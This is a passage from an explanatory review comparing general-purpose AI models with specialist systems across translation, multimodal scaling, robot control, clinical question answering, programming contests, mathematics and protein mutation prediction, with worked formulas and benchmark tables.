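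The researchers measured 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 grid from other training results. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. Sharing a script seemed to matter even more than belonging to the same family, perhaps because the languages can then share fragments of words. But the average score was negative even for languages with the same script, at −0.23, and was −0.39 for those with different scripts. Help was often one-sided. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, yet it had the most to lose from multilingual training.

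Longpre and colleagues also compared training a model for one language from scratch with fine-tuning a model already trained on about 400 languages. Fine-tuning was better at first, but training from scratch caught up after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and then did better. This comparison leaves out the computation already spent on the multilingual model. The advantage of broad pretraining faded with enough data, much as it did in the study of pulse recordings by Kataria and colleagues. However, few languages have hundreds of billions of tokens of text, so the broad model remains the better starting point for most of them.

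### Text, speech and images

Speech, images and computer code differ more from one another than languages do, since languages all have the same purpose. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, or modalities. They turned all the data into tokens, as Gato does, so that one network could predict all of it. A second of speech became 50 tokens and an image became 1,024.

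For a single modality i, their formula has the familiar three parts:

L(N, D_i) = E_i + A_i / N^(α_i) + B_i / D_i^(β_i)

E_i is the lowest loss possible, and the other two terms are the losses due to limited size and limited data. For a network trained on equal amounts of two modalities, i and j, the formula becomes

L(N, D_i, D_j) = [L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)] / 2 − C_ij + A_ij / N^(α_ij) + B_ij / (D_i + D_j)^(β_ij)

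- The part in square brackets, divided by two, is the average loss of two specialists of size N, one for each modality. A shared network would match it if the modalities neither helped nor hurt each other.
- C_ij is the most that the two modalities can help each other. It depends on how much information they have in common.
- A_ij / N^(α_ij) is the cost of competing for capacity, which falls as the network grows.
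- The last term is the cost of having limited data, which falls as the two datasets grow.

Sharing helps when C_ij is larger than the sum of the two penalties. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where C_ij equals that sum the competition barrier. The comparison is demanding for the shared network because two specialists of size N together have twice as many weights.

The paper doesn't list the constants for pairs of modalities, so this example uses invented values of C = 0.10, A = 32 and α = 0.25. It also assumes enough data to hold the data term at 0.02.

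| Weights | Capacity cost | Data cost | Benefit | Shared network's loss relative to the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.234 | 0.020 | 0.100 | +0.154 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.140 | 0.020 | 0.100 | +0.060 |
| 30 billion | 0.077 | 0.020 | 0.100 | −0.003 |

Training on the same two datasets together worsens results in the small networks and improves them slightly in the largest. The barrier is where 32 / N^0.25 = 0.08, so N^0.25 = 400 and N = 25.6 billion. With this amount of data, the advantage could never exceed 0.08 at any network size.

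For speech and text, the fitted formula predicted that crossing the barrier would take the least compute at 28.35 billion weights and 45.12 billion tokens. The researchers had fitted it only on models of up to 6.7 billion weights, so the prediction was well outside the fitted range. They then trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion weights on speech, on text and on both. The 30-billion model crossed the barrier, as predicted. This was a single test of one pair of modalities, close to the predicted point, so it gives little evidence of how large the benefit would become beyond it.

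Their training records also show signs of conflict between modalities. In one run with 2.7 billion weights, the error on speech stopped falling for about 15,000 steps. Such pauses were rarer in larger networks, but sudden jumps in gradient size were more common there, as they were in pairs of modalities that competed more strongly.

Pairing matters as well as the amount of each modality. Data is paired when the same example has both modalities, such as a picture with its caption. Ma and Narayanan (2026) point out in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* that earlier studies never separated pairing from amount. In their own experiments, they kept the amounts fixed and varied only the share of paired examples. In one, networks received images of digits and recordings of spoken digits. Some answers depended on one source or could come from either, but one answer was the last digit of the sum of a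 written and a spoken number, so neither source alone gave any information about it.

Unpaired images and recordings improved the other answers but never the sum. The networks learned the sum only from paired examples, and did no better than chance until they had seen about 2,900 different pairs, with 40,000 exposures in total. These networks were small and only classified examples, so the threshold won't carry over to large models. But the result suggests that C_ij depends on how developers put the data together and isn't a fixed property of speech and text.

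### Robots with different bodies

Robot data is expensive to collect, so borrowing it from other laboratories is attractive, but the same command can produce different movements on different machines. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 22 types of robot into a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. At the time of the experiments, data from nine robot arms was ready for training.

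The researchers reduced each robot's action to seven numbers, for the position, rotation and opening of the gripper, and divided each number's range into 256 bins. They did not align the robots' coordinate systems, so the network had to infer from the camera image what motion a given number would produce. They trained two models on the mixture. RT-1-X had 35 million weights, and RT-2-X had 55 billion and started from a model already trained on images and text from the web.

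In five laboratories with small datasets, RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own method in four. Its average success rate was 50% higher, in relative terms, than that of the laboratories' methods or of RT-1, the same network trained on one laboratory's data. The network's design was the same in both cases, so the extra data must have caused the gain over RT-1. Where there was already a lot of data, RT-1-X did worse than RT-1:

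| Test site | RT-1 (one dataset) | RT-1-X (nine robots) | RT-2-X (nine robots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google | 92% | 73% | 91% |

As in translation, there were gains where data was scarce and losses where it was plentiful. O'Neill and colleagues write that the larger model, RT-2-X, outperformed RT-1, but their figures show a clear lead only at Stanford. RT-2-X is about 1,500 times larger than RT-1, so we can't tell from this table how much the data from the other robots helped.

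RT-2 and RT-2-X both have 55 billion weights and the same web pretraining, but RT-2's robot data came only from the Google robot, while RT-2-X was also trained on data from other robots. On new objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-2-X 61%. On skills that appeared only in another robot's recordings, the rates were 27.3% and 75.8%. RT-2-X fell to 42.8% when the researchers removed the dataset containing those skills from its training, so most of the benefit came from demonstrations of the skills by a different arm. This transfer between robots is useful, but it is much narrower than learning a skill that no robot had demonstrated.

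Later models have extended this kind of transfer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested each of three robots on tasks recorded only on another robot. Models trained on a single robot did poorly, while a model trained on several did significantly better. The size of the improvement depended on how much data the tested robot already had. *π0.7* (2026) reports a robot-control model that transferred tasks to robots with quite different bodies, without demonstrations of those tasks on the new robots. The model adapted its strategy to the new body rather than simply copying the original motion.

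How developers represent actions can determine whether skills transfer between robots. In the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), a robot attempted four tasks for which it had no demonstrations, relying on similar skills from a different robot. It succeeded 55% of the time when the developers gave matching movements the same positions in the model's output, 12.5% when they aligned the movements only partly, and 7.5% when they lined up each robot's numbers without regard to what they meant. The robots were equally similar in all three versions, but the network made much use of that similarity only in the first. The gap is large, though the tests were small, with ten attempts at a task.

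Training one model on more robots can also make it worse at controlling some of them. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) trained simulated robots to walk by applying RL to recorded data. With expert recordings, the shared model learned as well as separate ones. When many of the recordings were poor, four-legged robots still gained from sharing, probably because they supplied most of the data. Two-legged robots, which had few similar robots to learn from, did much worse than when trained alone. This loss occurred only when poor recordings and sharing were combined.

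### More kinds of data or simply more data

Most studies that increase the variety of robots also increase the amount of data. *CIALLO* (2026) trained a model on three, five and eight kinds of robot for the same number of steps. The model's error in reconstructing one robot's actions from images fell from 0.1129 to 0.1074 and then to 0.0938. Equal training time makes this a better test than most, but adding robots also added new recordings, and the paper credits both the variety and the extra data. *EgoX* (2026) also used more data in its broader mixtures. It compared no pretraining with pretraining on videos of people, then added recordings of other robots, and finally added the target robot's own recordings of other tasks. The full combination helped, and human video alone improved performance under unfamiliar conditions in five of six robot-task combinations.

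Evidence is mixed on whether training on more types of robot improves generalisation. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026), a position paper, points to research on robot walking in which adding types of robot led to broader generalisation than adding data from the same robots. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that a model pretrained on one type of robot could adapt well to a different one. A model pretrained on many types, including the target robot, was only slightly better with 125 demonstrations per task. The paper concludes that good data from one robot can be a workable substitute for variety.

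*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, leaves the same uncertainty. The researchers trained 89 robot-control models and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts. Adding data from other robots improved performance on unseen tasks and under changed conditions. But this also more than tripled the total amount of data, since it added 1,150 hours from 12 other robot setups to 523 hours of recordings from the target robot.

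Every model in that study also started from a network pretrained on images and text. Training on robot data alone damaged the network's understanding of both, while adding the other kinds of useful data largely preserved it. Some of the benefit of a broad mixture may therefore come from preventing the loss of earlier abilities, which would not help a model trained from scratch.

O'Neill and colleagues tested how much web pretraining matters by training two versions of RT-2-X, each with 5 billion weights, on the same robot data. One started from random weights and the other from web-pretrained weights. On skills from other robots, the pretrained version succeeded in 48.7% of attempts and the version trained from scratch in 0%. With new objects and surroundings, the rates were 47% and 1%. A network of that size probably needs far more robot data to learn from scratch than they had, so the result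 doesn't rule out learning from robot data alone. It does mean that the large RT-X models' gains from combining data from different robots depended on broad pretraining.

Training on several robots can also help a much smaller network control a new one. *X-Box* (2026) trained a four-layer network to make three humanoid robots follow recorded movements, then trained it further on a fourth robot with about 20 minutes of motion data. After the early part of this further training, the network followed the movements more accurately than one trained from scratch on the fourth robot. But a network pretrained on only one robot also did better on a new robot than one trained from scratch, so at least some of the advantage did not require a variety of robots.

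## Medicine and programming contests: general language models against specialised systems

In translation and robotics, researchers usually trained the specialist themselves, so they knew what data it had been trained on. In medicine and programming, the specialist is more often a finished system with a general language model inside it. Its developers may have fine-tuned that model on medical text, connected it to a search engine for medical journals, or written a program that picks the best of its answers. Comparisons with such systems can show whether adapting a general model to one field is worthwhile, but not how well a language model trained only on that field would do.

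### An early specialist in finance

Bloomberg, the financial data company, came closer to training a specialist from scratch. BloombergGPT, which it described in March 2023, had 50 billion weights. It was trained on about 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text, so almost half of its training data came from outside finance. On most financial tasks it did better than the open general models that Bloomberg tested, one of which was more than three times its size.

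GPT-4 appeared in the same month as BloombergGPT. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions that required calculations from company reports, and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at finding the names of people and organisations in financial documents. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, but it was presumably much larger, so its advantage may have come from scale rather than breadth.

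### General models against two clinical tools

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are assistants that answer doctors' questions using language models that search medical sources first. The companies don't disclose which models they use or how they trained them. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 public test questions, and the general models did better.

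The journal *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, with newer models and three tests:

- MedQA: 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- HealthBench: 500 health questions from a collection by OpenAI, with criteria from physicians for grading the answers.
- Real clinical queries: 100 questions that clinicians had typed into a hospital's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve doctors scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

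The scores on the first two tests come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The doctors' scores come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (0–100) | Doctors' scores (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
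| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led on all three tests, sometimes narrowly. On MedQA, Claude answered only three more of the 500 questions correctly than OpenEvidence. Doctors rated the lowest-scoring general model 0.28 points above the better clinical tool. Google AI Overview, the free summary that appears above ordinary search results, did about as well as the two clinical tools.

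All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools overall, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The doctors found no significant differences in how often the systems gave harmful advice or invented facts. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the questions, while the general models and OpenEvidence declined 1% to 3%.

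### Objections to the study

The journal's reviewers raised several objections to the first version. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have been trained on their questions and answers. OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model won that test, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, had done all the grading. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the 100 clinical queries, which had never been public, and by replacing the single grader with a majority vote of three models. One reviewer thought some circularity remained, because these were the same three general models that the study was testing. The researchers agreed, and now treat the doctors' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

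The conditions were also unequal. The researchers queried the general models through a programming interface, with web search on, but had to type questions for the clinical tools into a browser because those tools had no public programming interface. Browser versions may carry hidden instructions or length limits. The researchers acknowledge this limitation but chose not to equalise the length or format of the answers, since doctors have to use the clinical tools as they are.

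Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, raised a different concern in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news article on the dispute (Spichak, 2026). She expected doctors to prefer the general models partly because they are more fluent and conversational. The scores give this some support, since OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four qualities, its other three scores averaged about 3.37, which is closer to the general models' overall scores but still below them.

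The doctors' optional written comments on low-scoring answers also suggest that style was only part of the problem. The researchers sorted the comments by type of fault and counted 52 faults for OpenEvidence, of which 27 concerned missing clinical content or safety information and 13 concerned disorganised answers. They counted 21 faults for GPT-5.2 and 8 for Gemini. The researchers devised the categories after reading the comments, so these counts are only a rough guide.

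OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology, and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that they stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests as their institution and the journal required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce the study. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the full set.

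Even if the allegation is true, the doctors did not know which system they were scoring, which limits how far the researchers' interests could have affected the ratings. The choice of questions is harder to defend, because clinicians had originally asked a version of GPT all 100 of them, and they may ask a general chatbot different things from those they would ask a medical reference tool.

### Two studies that favoured clinical tools

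Later in June 2026, the preprint *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result, using 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. In the study, 149 doctors saw pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without the systems' names, and judged which answer was better. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search.

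The main measure was the win difference:

Win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that always wins scores 100%, and one that wins as often as it loses scores zero. OpenEvidence scored 24.7% for accuracy, Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. Against GPT-5.5 alone, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, so they judged the two about equal in the remaining 40.3%. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. Its largest lead was on quality of sources, at 38.8%, but the doctors in this main analysis saw only the text of the answers, without the citations. Among a smaller group who saw the citations, its lead was 59.3%.

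OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the doctors who took part. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% of them completed the survey. None of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician who analysed the results did not know which system was which.

The published data allow some checks for bias. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 33.8% among doctors with an account on its platform and 22.6% among those without one, so familiarity may explain part of the lead but not all. Doctors also tended to prefer the longer answer, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence won more often than it lost even when its answer was shorter, which was not true of any general model.

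Feng and colleagues also included 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence again came first, with a win difference of 14.1% for accuracy. In the *Nature Medicine* study, it had scored 14 points below the weakest general model on HealthBench questions. The two studies used different questions and mostly different model versions, and OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June. The grading also differed. The *Nature Medicine* study had AI models check answers against fixed criteria, while Feng and colleagues had doctors compare two answers directly. When Feng and colleagues gave the doctors' task to the three general models, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The models mostly agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but not about how to rank the rest.

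*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from outside this dispute about clinical tools. Its test has 100 cases adapted from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, with ten variants of each case. Panels of three doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or prescribing a drug. A severe error means recommending an action that all three considered severely harmful, or leaving out one whose absence all three considered severely harmful.

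Severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Four clinical tools had lower rates than all 20 general and medical language models in the main comparison. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Asking for complete recommendations improved the general models' overall scores but lowered those of the clinical tools, probably because the tools already contained carefully written instructions. The clinical tools still did better than the four best general models under every prompt. Three of the researchers consult for Google, but this would not explain the result, since Google's models were among those the clinical tools outperformed.

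Wu and colleagues also tested some clinical products by hand. In every available comparison, the product scored lower by hand than through its programming interface. The tests took place up to two months apart, so an update could explain some of the difference, but the results still support the reviewers' concern that using the browser put the clinical tools at a disadvantage in the *Nature Medicine* study.

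The ranking therefore seems to depend on whose questions the researchers use, how they access each system and who grades the answers. None of the three studies compares a clinical tool with the general model inside it, which would be the most direct way to measure what the medical adaptation adds. All three score the systems' answers rather than measure patients' health. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to say whether any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

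### What medical training adds to smaller models

MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, allows part of that comparison because general versions of the same size exist. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that medical training caused only small losses on tests of general ability. Larger general models often did better on medical tasks, but MedGemma outperformed some much larger ones on medical images. Its version with 4 billion weights needed about one five-hundredth of the computation of the most computationally demanding rival. For a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers, a specialist may be the better choice even if a large general model is more accurate.

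Results in separate branches of medicine are mixed. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. MedGemma did better than nearly all the general models at identifying specific disorders, but scored 81.7% on treatment plans and 87.7% on series of linked questions, where the best general models scored around 96%. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, divides his work similarly. He told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

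*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that a larger MedGemma often came second, while the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning does not work, because the models also differed in age, amount of training and overall ability. Many medical models start from older or smaller general models, so a newer general model can beat them even if the medical training helped.

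### OpenAI's o1, o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI has published a clearer example of this in programming, where both the specialist and the general model it was built from are known. A computer also checks the answers, so the results do not depend on whether a reader likes the writing. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The first, o1, is a general model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. OpenAI made the second, o1-ioi, by continuing o1's RL with difficult programming problems and adding a procedure for choosing among its answers. The third, o3, is o1's general successor.

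The table gives their ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. OpenAI simulated contests held after the models' training data ended.

| System | Rating | Better than |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (general, without long reasoning) | 808 | 11% of competitors |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra coding RL only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
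| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

Specialisation raised o1's Codeforces rating by 541 points. The extra training added 134 points, a simple filter added 285, and the rest of the hand-built procedure added 122. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, so a competitor with a 134-point lead finishes ahead about 68% of the time. The next general model was rated 510 points above the complete specialised system, a lead that corresponds to finishing ahead about 95% of the time.

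OpenAI had designed o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Problems consist of subtasks that earn partial credit. The selection procedure for o1-ioi had five steps:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each.
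2. Have the model write programs that produce test inputs, and others that check whether those inputs are valid. Keep an input if at least 75% of the checkers accept it.
3. Run the candidate programs on 256 such inputs and group together those that always give the same outputs.
4. Score the groups using a learned measure of quality, with penalties for failed tests.
5. Submit the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtasks, and stop work on a subtask once a program solves it.

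In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs per problem at random would have earned 156 points on average, so the selection procedure added 57. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had evidently written many good programs that the procedure did not select under the lower limit.

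OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems, and it scored 395.64 within the normal limit. o3 generated 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. This selection method uses no knowledge of programming. For some problems, o3 also checked its work by writing a second program that was slow but simple, then comparing its outputs with those of the fast program meant for submission. OpenAI's engineers had not programmed this strategy, which emerged during RL.

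The result fits the pattern Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*, but it doesn't show that o3 did better because its training was broad. OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1, and the version tested on the olympiad problems also had more recent training data. OpenAI does not disclose how much of o3's reinforcement learning was on programming, and it may have been a great deal. A fairer test would give o3 the same extra contest training and selection procedure as o1-ioi, or train a model only on programming with as much computation as o3, but OpenAI reports neither.

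A general model has the practical advantage that improving it also helps with other work. On a test of repairing faults in real software, where OpenAI used no contest-specific methods, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. A selection procedure built around the olympiad's subtasks and submission limit would be of little use on that test.

### Specialised contest systems in 2025 and 2026

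Hand-built procedures remained useful after o3. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights OpenAI has published, without extra contest training. They generated 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad and grouped them by behaviour, much as OpenAI had done. The model then compared pairs of programs from different groups, and the team submitted programs from the groups with the most wins. This scored 446.75, above the gold threshold of 438.3 and almost 50% higher than the 300.10 scored by choosing randomly from the same programs.

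In September 2026, researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA reported that their specialised system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 olympiad, above the best human contestant's 498.27 (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). They ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, under the same time and submission limits as the contestants and without internet access. But it was not an official entrant, and it used up to 760 advanced graphics processors.

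This is the best evidence here that specialisation still helps at the highest level. But the researchers made the specialists by fine-tuning general models, from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, on worked solutions that other general models had written. The table shows average scores from a single attempt at the 2025 problems. The specialists' names end in CC. Active weights are those the model uses for any one token.

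| Model | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (3 billion active weights) | 21.7% |
| Nano-CC, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then RL | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (55 billion active weights) | 45.5% |
| Ultra-CC, taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.7% |
| Ultra-CC, taught by GLM-5.2 | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (general model) | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2 (general model) | 66.0% |

Specialisation more than doubled the small model's score and lifted it above the general Ultra, which uses about 18 times as many weights per token. With the same teacher, the larger model gained only 5.2 percentage points, though it also received less contest training and no coding RL. With a better teacher, it gained 13.9 points. All three specialists still scored below the general models that taught them. On another set of contest problems, LiveCodeBench Pro, both specialists taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat it,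 scoring 71.6% and 74.5% against its 69.5%, but GLM-5.2 scored higher than both, at 83.8%.

Repeated attempts made up for a weaker model. In each round of a procedure called GenCorrect, the system generated up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to guide the next round. At the 2025 olympiad, Nano-CC scored 291 points with a single attempt and 468 over five rounds, while the Ultra-CC taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 304 to 502.

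For the 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues used the version of Ultra-CC taught by GLM-5.2. They compressed its weights to make it 3.7 times as fast, which lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. They accepted the lower score because the extra speed allowed many more attempts in the available time. In the last round, they also generated 1,000 programs per problem and used a more elaborate method to choose among them. This change in procedure may have made little difference, since the standard procedure averaged 521.72 in five later runs, one of which scored higher than the live system.

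The main results do not include GenCorrect runs with GLM-5.2 or the original Ultra, so it is unclear how much of the victory came from contest training and how much from GenCorrect, which might have worked as well with a general model. The comparison also covers only models with published weights, which excludes the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI had already reported a gold medal score at the 2025 olympiad, equivalent to sixth place among the human contestants, without fully disclosing its methods.

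### General models in mathematics

Specialised systems held an early lead in mathematics too. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver medal standard, but people first had to translate the problems into formal languages. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold medal standard working in ordinary English. Google's model had received some specialised help, including a collection of solved problems and advice on how to approach olympiad questions.

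By late 2026, general models were proving results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, when Claude got well ahead of him.

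People also use Claude for programming, writing and many other kinds of work, so a model does not have to specialise in mathematics to do it at this level. But Anthropic does not publish how much of its models' training is mathematical, so it is unclear from the proofs how much the models' breadth contributed, or how far mathematical training alone would improve their other abilities.

Some new specialised research systems are built around general models, as the contest systems are. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day.

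## Proteins: specialist predictors against general language models

Mathematicians and programmers leave a large written record that a language model can learn from. Much of what biologists know about proteins is instead stored in databases as strings of letters and tables of coordinates. A specialist model trained on those databases therefore has information that a general model may lack.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. The chain usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take months or years.

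### What AlphaFold takes in and puts out

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the string. AlphaFold 2, the version from 2021, does this in four steps:

1. A search program looks through databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines them up so that matching positions fall in the same column. This is called an alignment. The program can also fetch the measured shapes of similar proteins.
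2. A neural network compares the alignment with a table that has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain, and uses each to improve the other. The table comes to describe how the amino acids lie relative to one another.
3. A second part of the network turns this description into a position in space for each atom. The result goes back into the network for a few more rounds.
4. The output is a set of 3D coordinates, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

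The alignment is useful because evolution has already tested many changes to the protein. Suppose that positions 12 and 57 touch in the folded chain and that opposite electric charges hold them together. A mutation that reverses one charge may ruin the protein unless another mutation reverses the other. The surviving relatives might look like this:

| Species | Position 12 | Position 57 |
|---|---|---|
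| A | positive | negative |
| B | positive | negative |
| C | negative | positive |
| D | negative | positive |

The pattern across many rows suggests that the two positions touch, though no single row shows it. AlphaFold also learned from more than 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured and placed in a public archive.

Ordinary text contains little of the sequence and structure data that specialist protein models learn from. A paper may report that a mutation at position 12 stops an enzyme from working, but it rarely prints the sequences of a thousand related proteins or the coordinates of every atom. Developers can add such data to a general model's training, but then the model is learning from the specialists' databases as well as from text.

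### ESMFold2: a specialist from a general method

A predictor can also learn evolutionary patterns during training instead of reading them from an alignment each time. Protein language models train on millions of protein sequences, usually by predicting hidden amino acids. To do this well, a network has to learn which amino acids tend to occur together, so its weights store some of what an alignment would show. ESMFold, which Meta introduced in 2022, used such a model to predict a protein's shape from its sequence alone. It was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate on average.

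ESMFold2, from the research organisation Biohub, is a later member of the same family. Its underlying method, training a network to predict missing pieces of data, is general and works in much the same way on English, music or DNA. The DNA model Evo 2 was also built this way. But ESMFold2 works only on proteins, so it is a specialist built by a general method, like the winning systems in Sutton's essay.

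Protein models that fill in hidden amino acids are good at judging mutations, while models that predict each amino acid from the ones before it can generate new proteins. In *No Generation without Representation*, Eris (2026) borrowed several design features from recent language models to build one small network, with 309 million weights, that does both. Training it took the equivalent of 40 hours on one advanced graphics processor.

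### How to score a prediction about mutations

Predicting the effects of mutations allows a more direct comparison with general models, because the answer is a ranking rather than a set of coordinates. Laboratories make thousands of variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. The ProteinGym collection contains 217 of these experiments, or assays. They cover more than 2.5 million mutations and measure properties such as stability, binding and activity, according to *Evolutionary profiles for protein fitness prediction*.

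A protein language model can rank the variants without having seen any of the measurements. For a change at one position, a common score is

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(original amino acid)

where p is the probability the model gives to each amino acid at that position. If the original has a probability of 0.40 and the new one 0.02, the score is log(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0. A strongly negative score means that the new amino acid would be unusual there in a natural protein, so the mutation is probably harmful. Hou et al. (2026) report that models trained without laboratory measurements often match or surpass models trained with them.

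Researchers then compare the predicted order with the measured one, usually by Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of variants and d is the difference between a variant's true rank and its predicted rank. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and random guessing averages 0. The table shows an invented example with five variants.

| Variant | Measured activity | True rank | Predictor X | Predictor Y |
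|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 70% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 50% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 5% | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For X, the squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. For Y, they add up to 4 + 0 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, so ρ = 0.5. Neither predictor ranks the best variant first. A laboratory that can test only one variant would do better with X, which ranks B first, even though Y has the higher correlation.

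### General models on ProteinGym

PG-LLM, a 2026 benchmark, compared 13 general language models with 95 protein predictors on the 217 assays. Claude Opus 5 had an average rank correlation of 0.406. ESM2-650M, a 2022 protein language model with 650 million weights, scored 0.411, and the leading specialist, VenusREM, scored 0.523.

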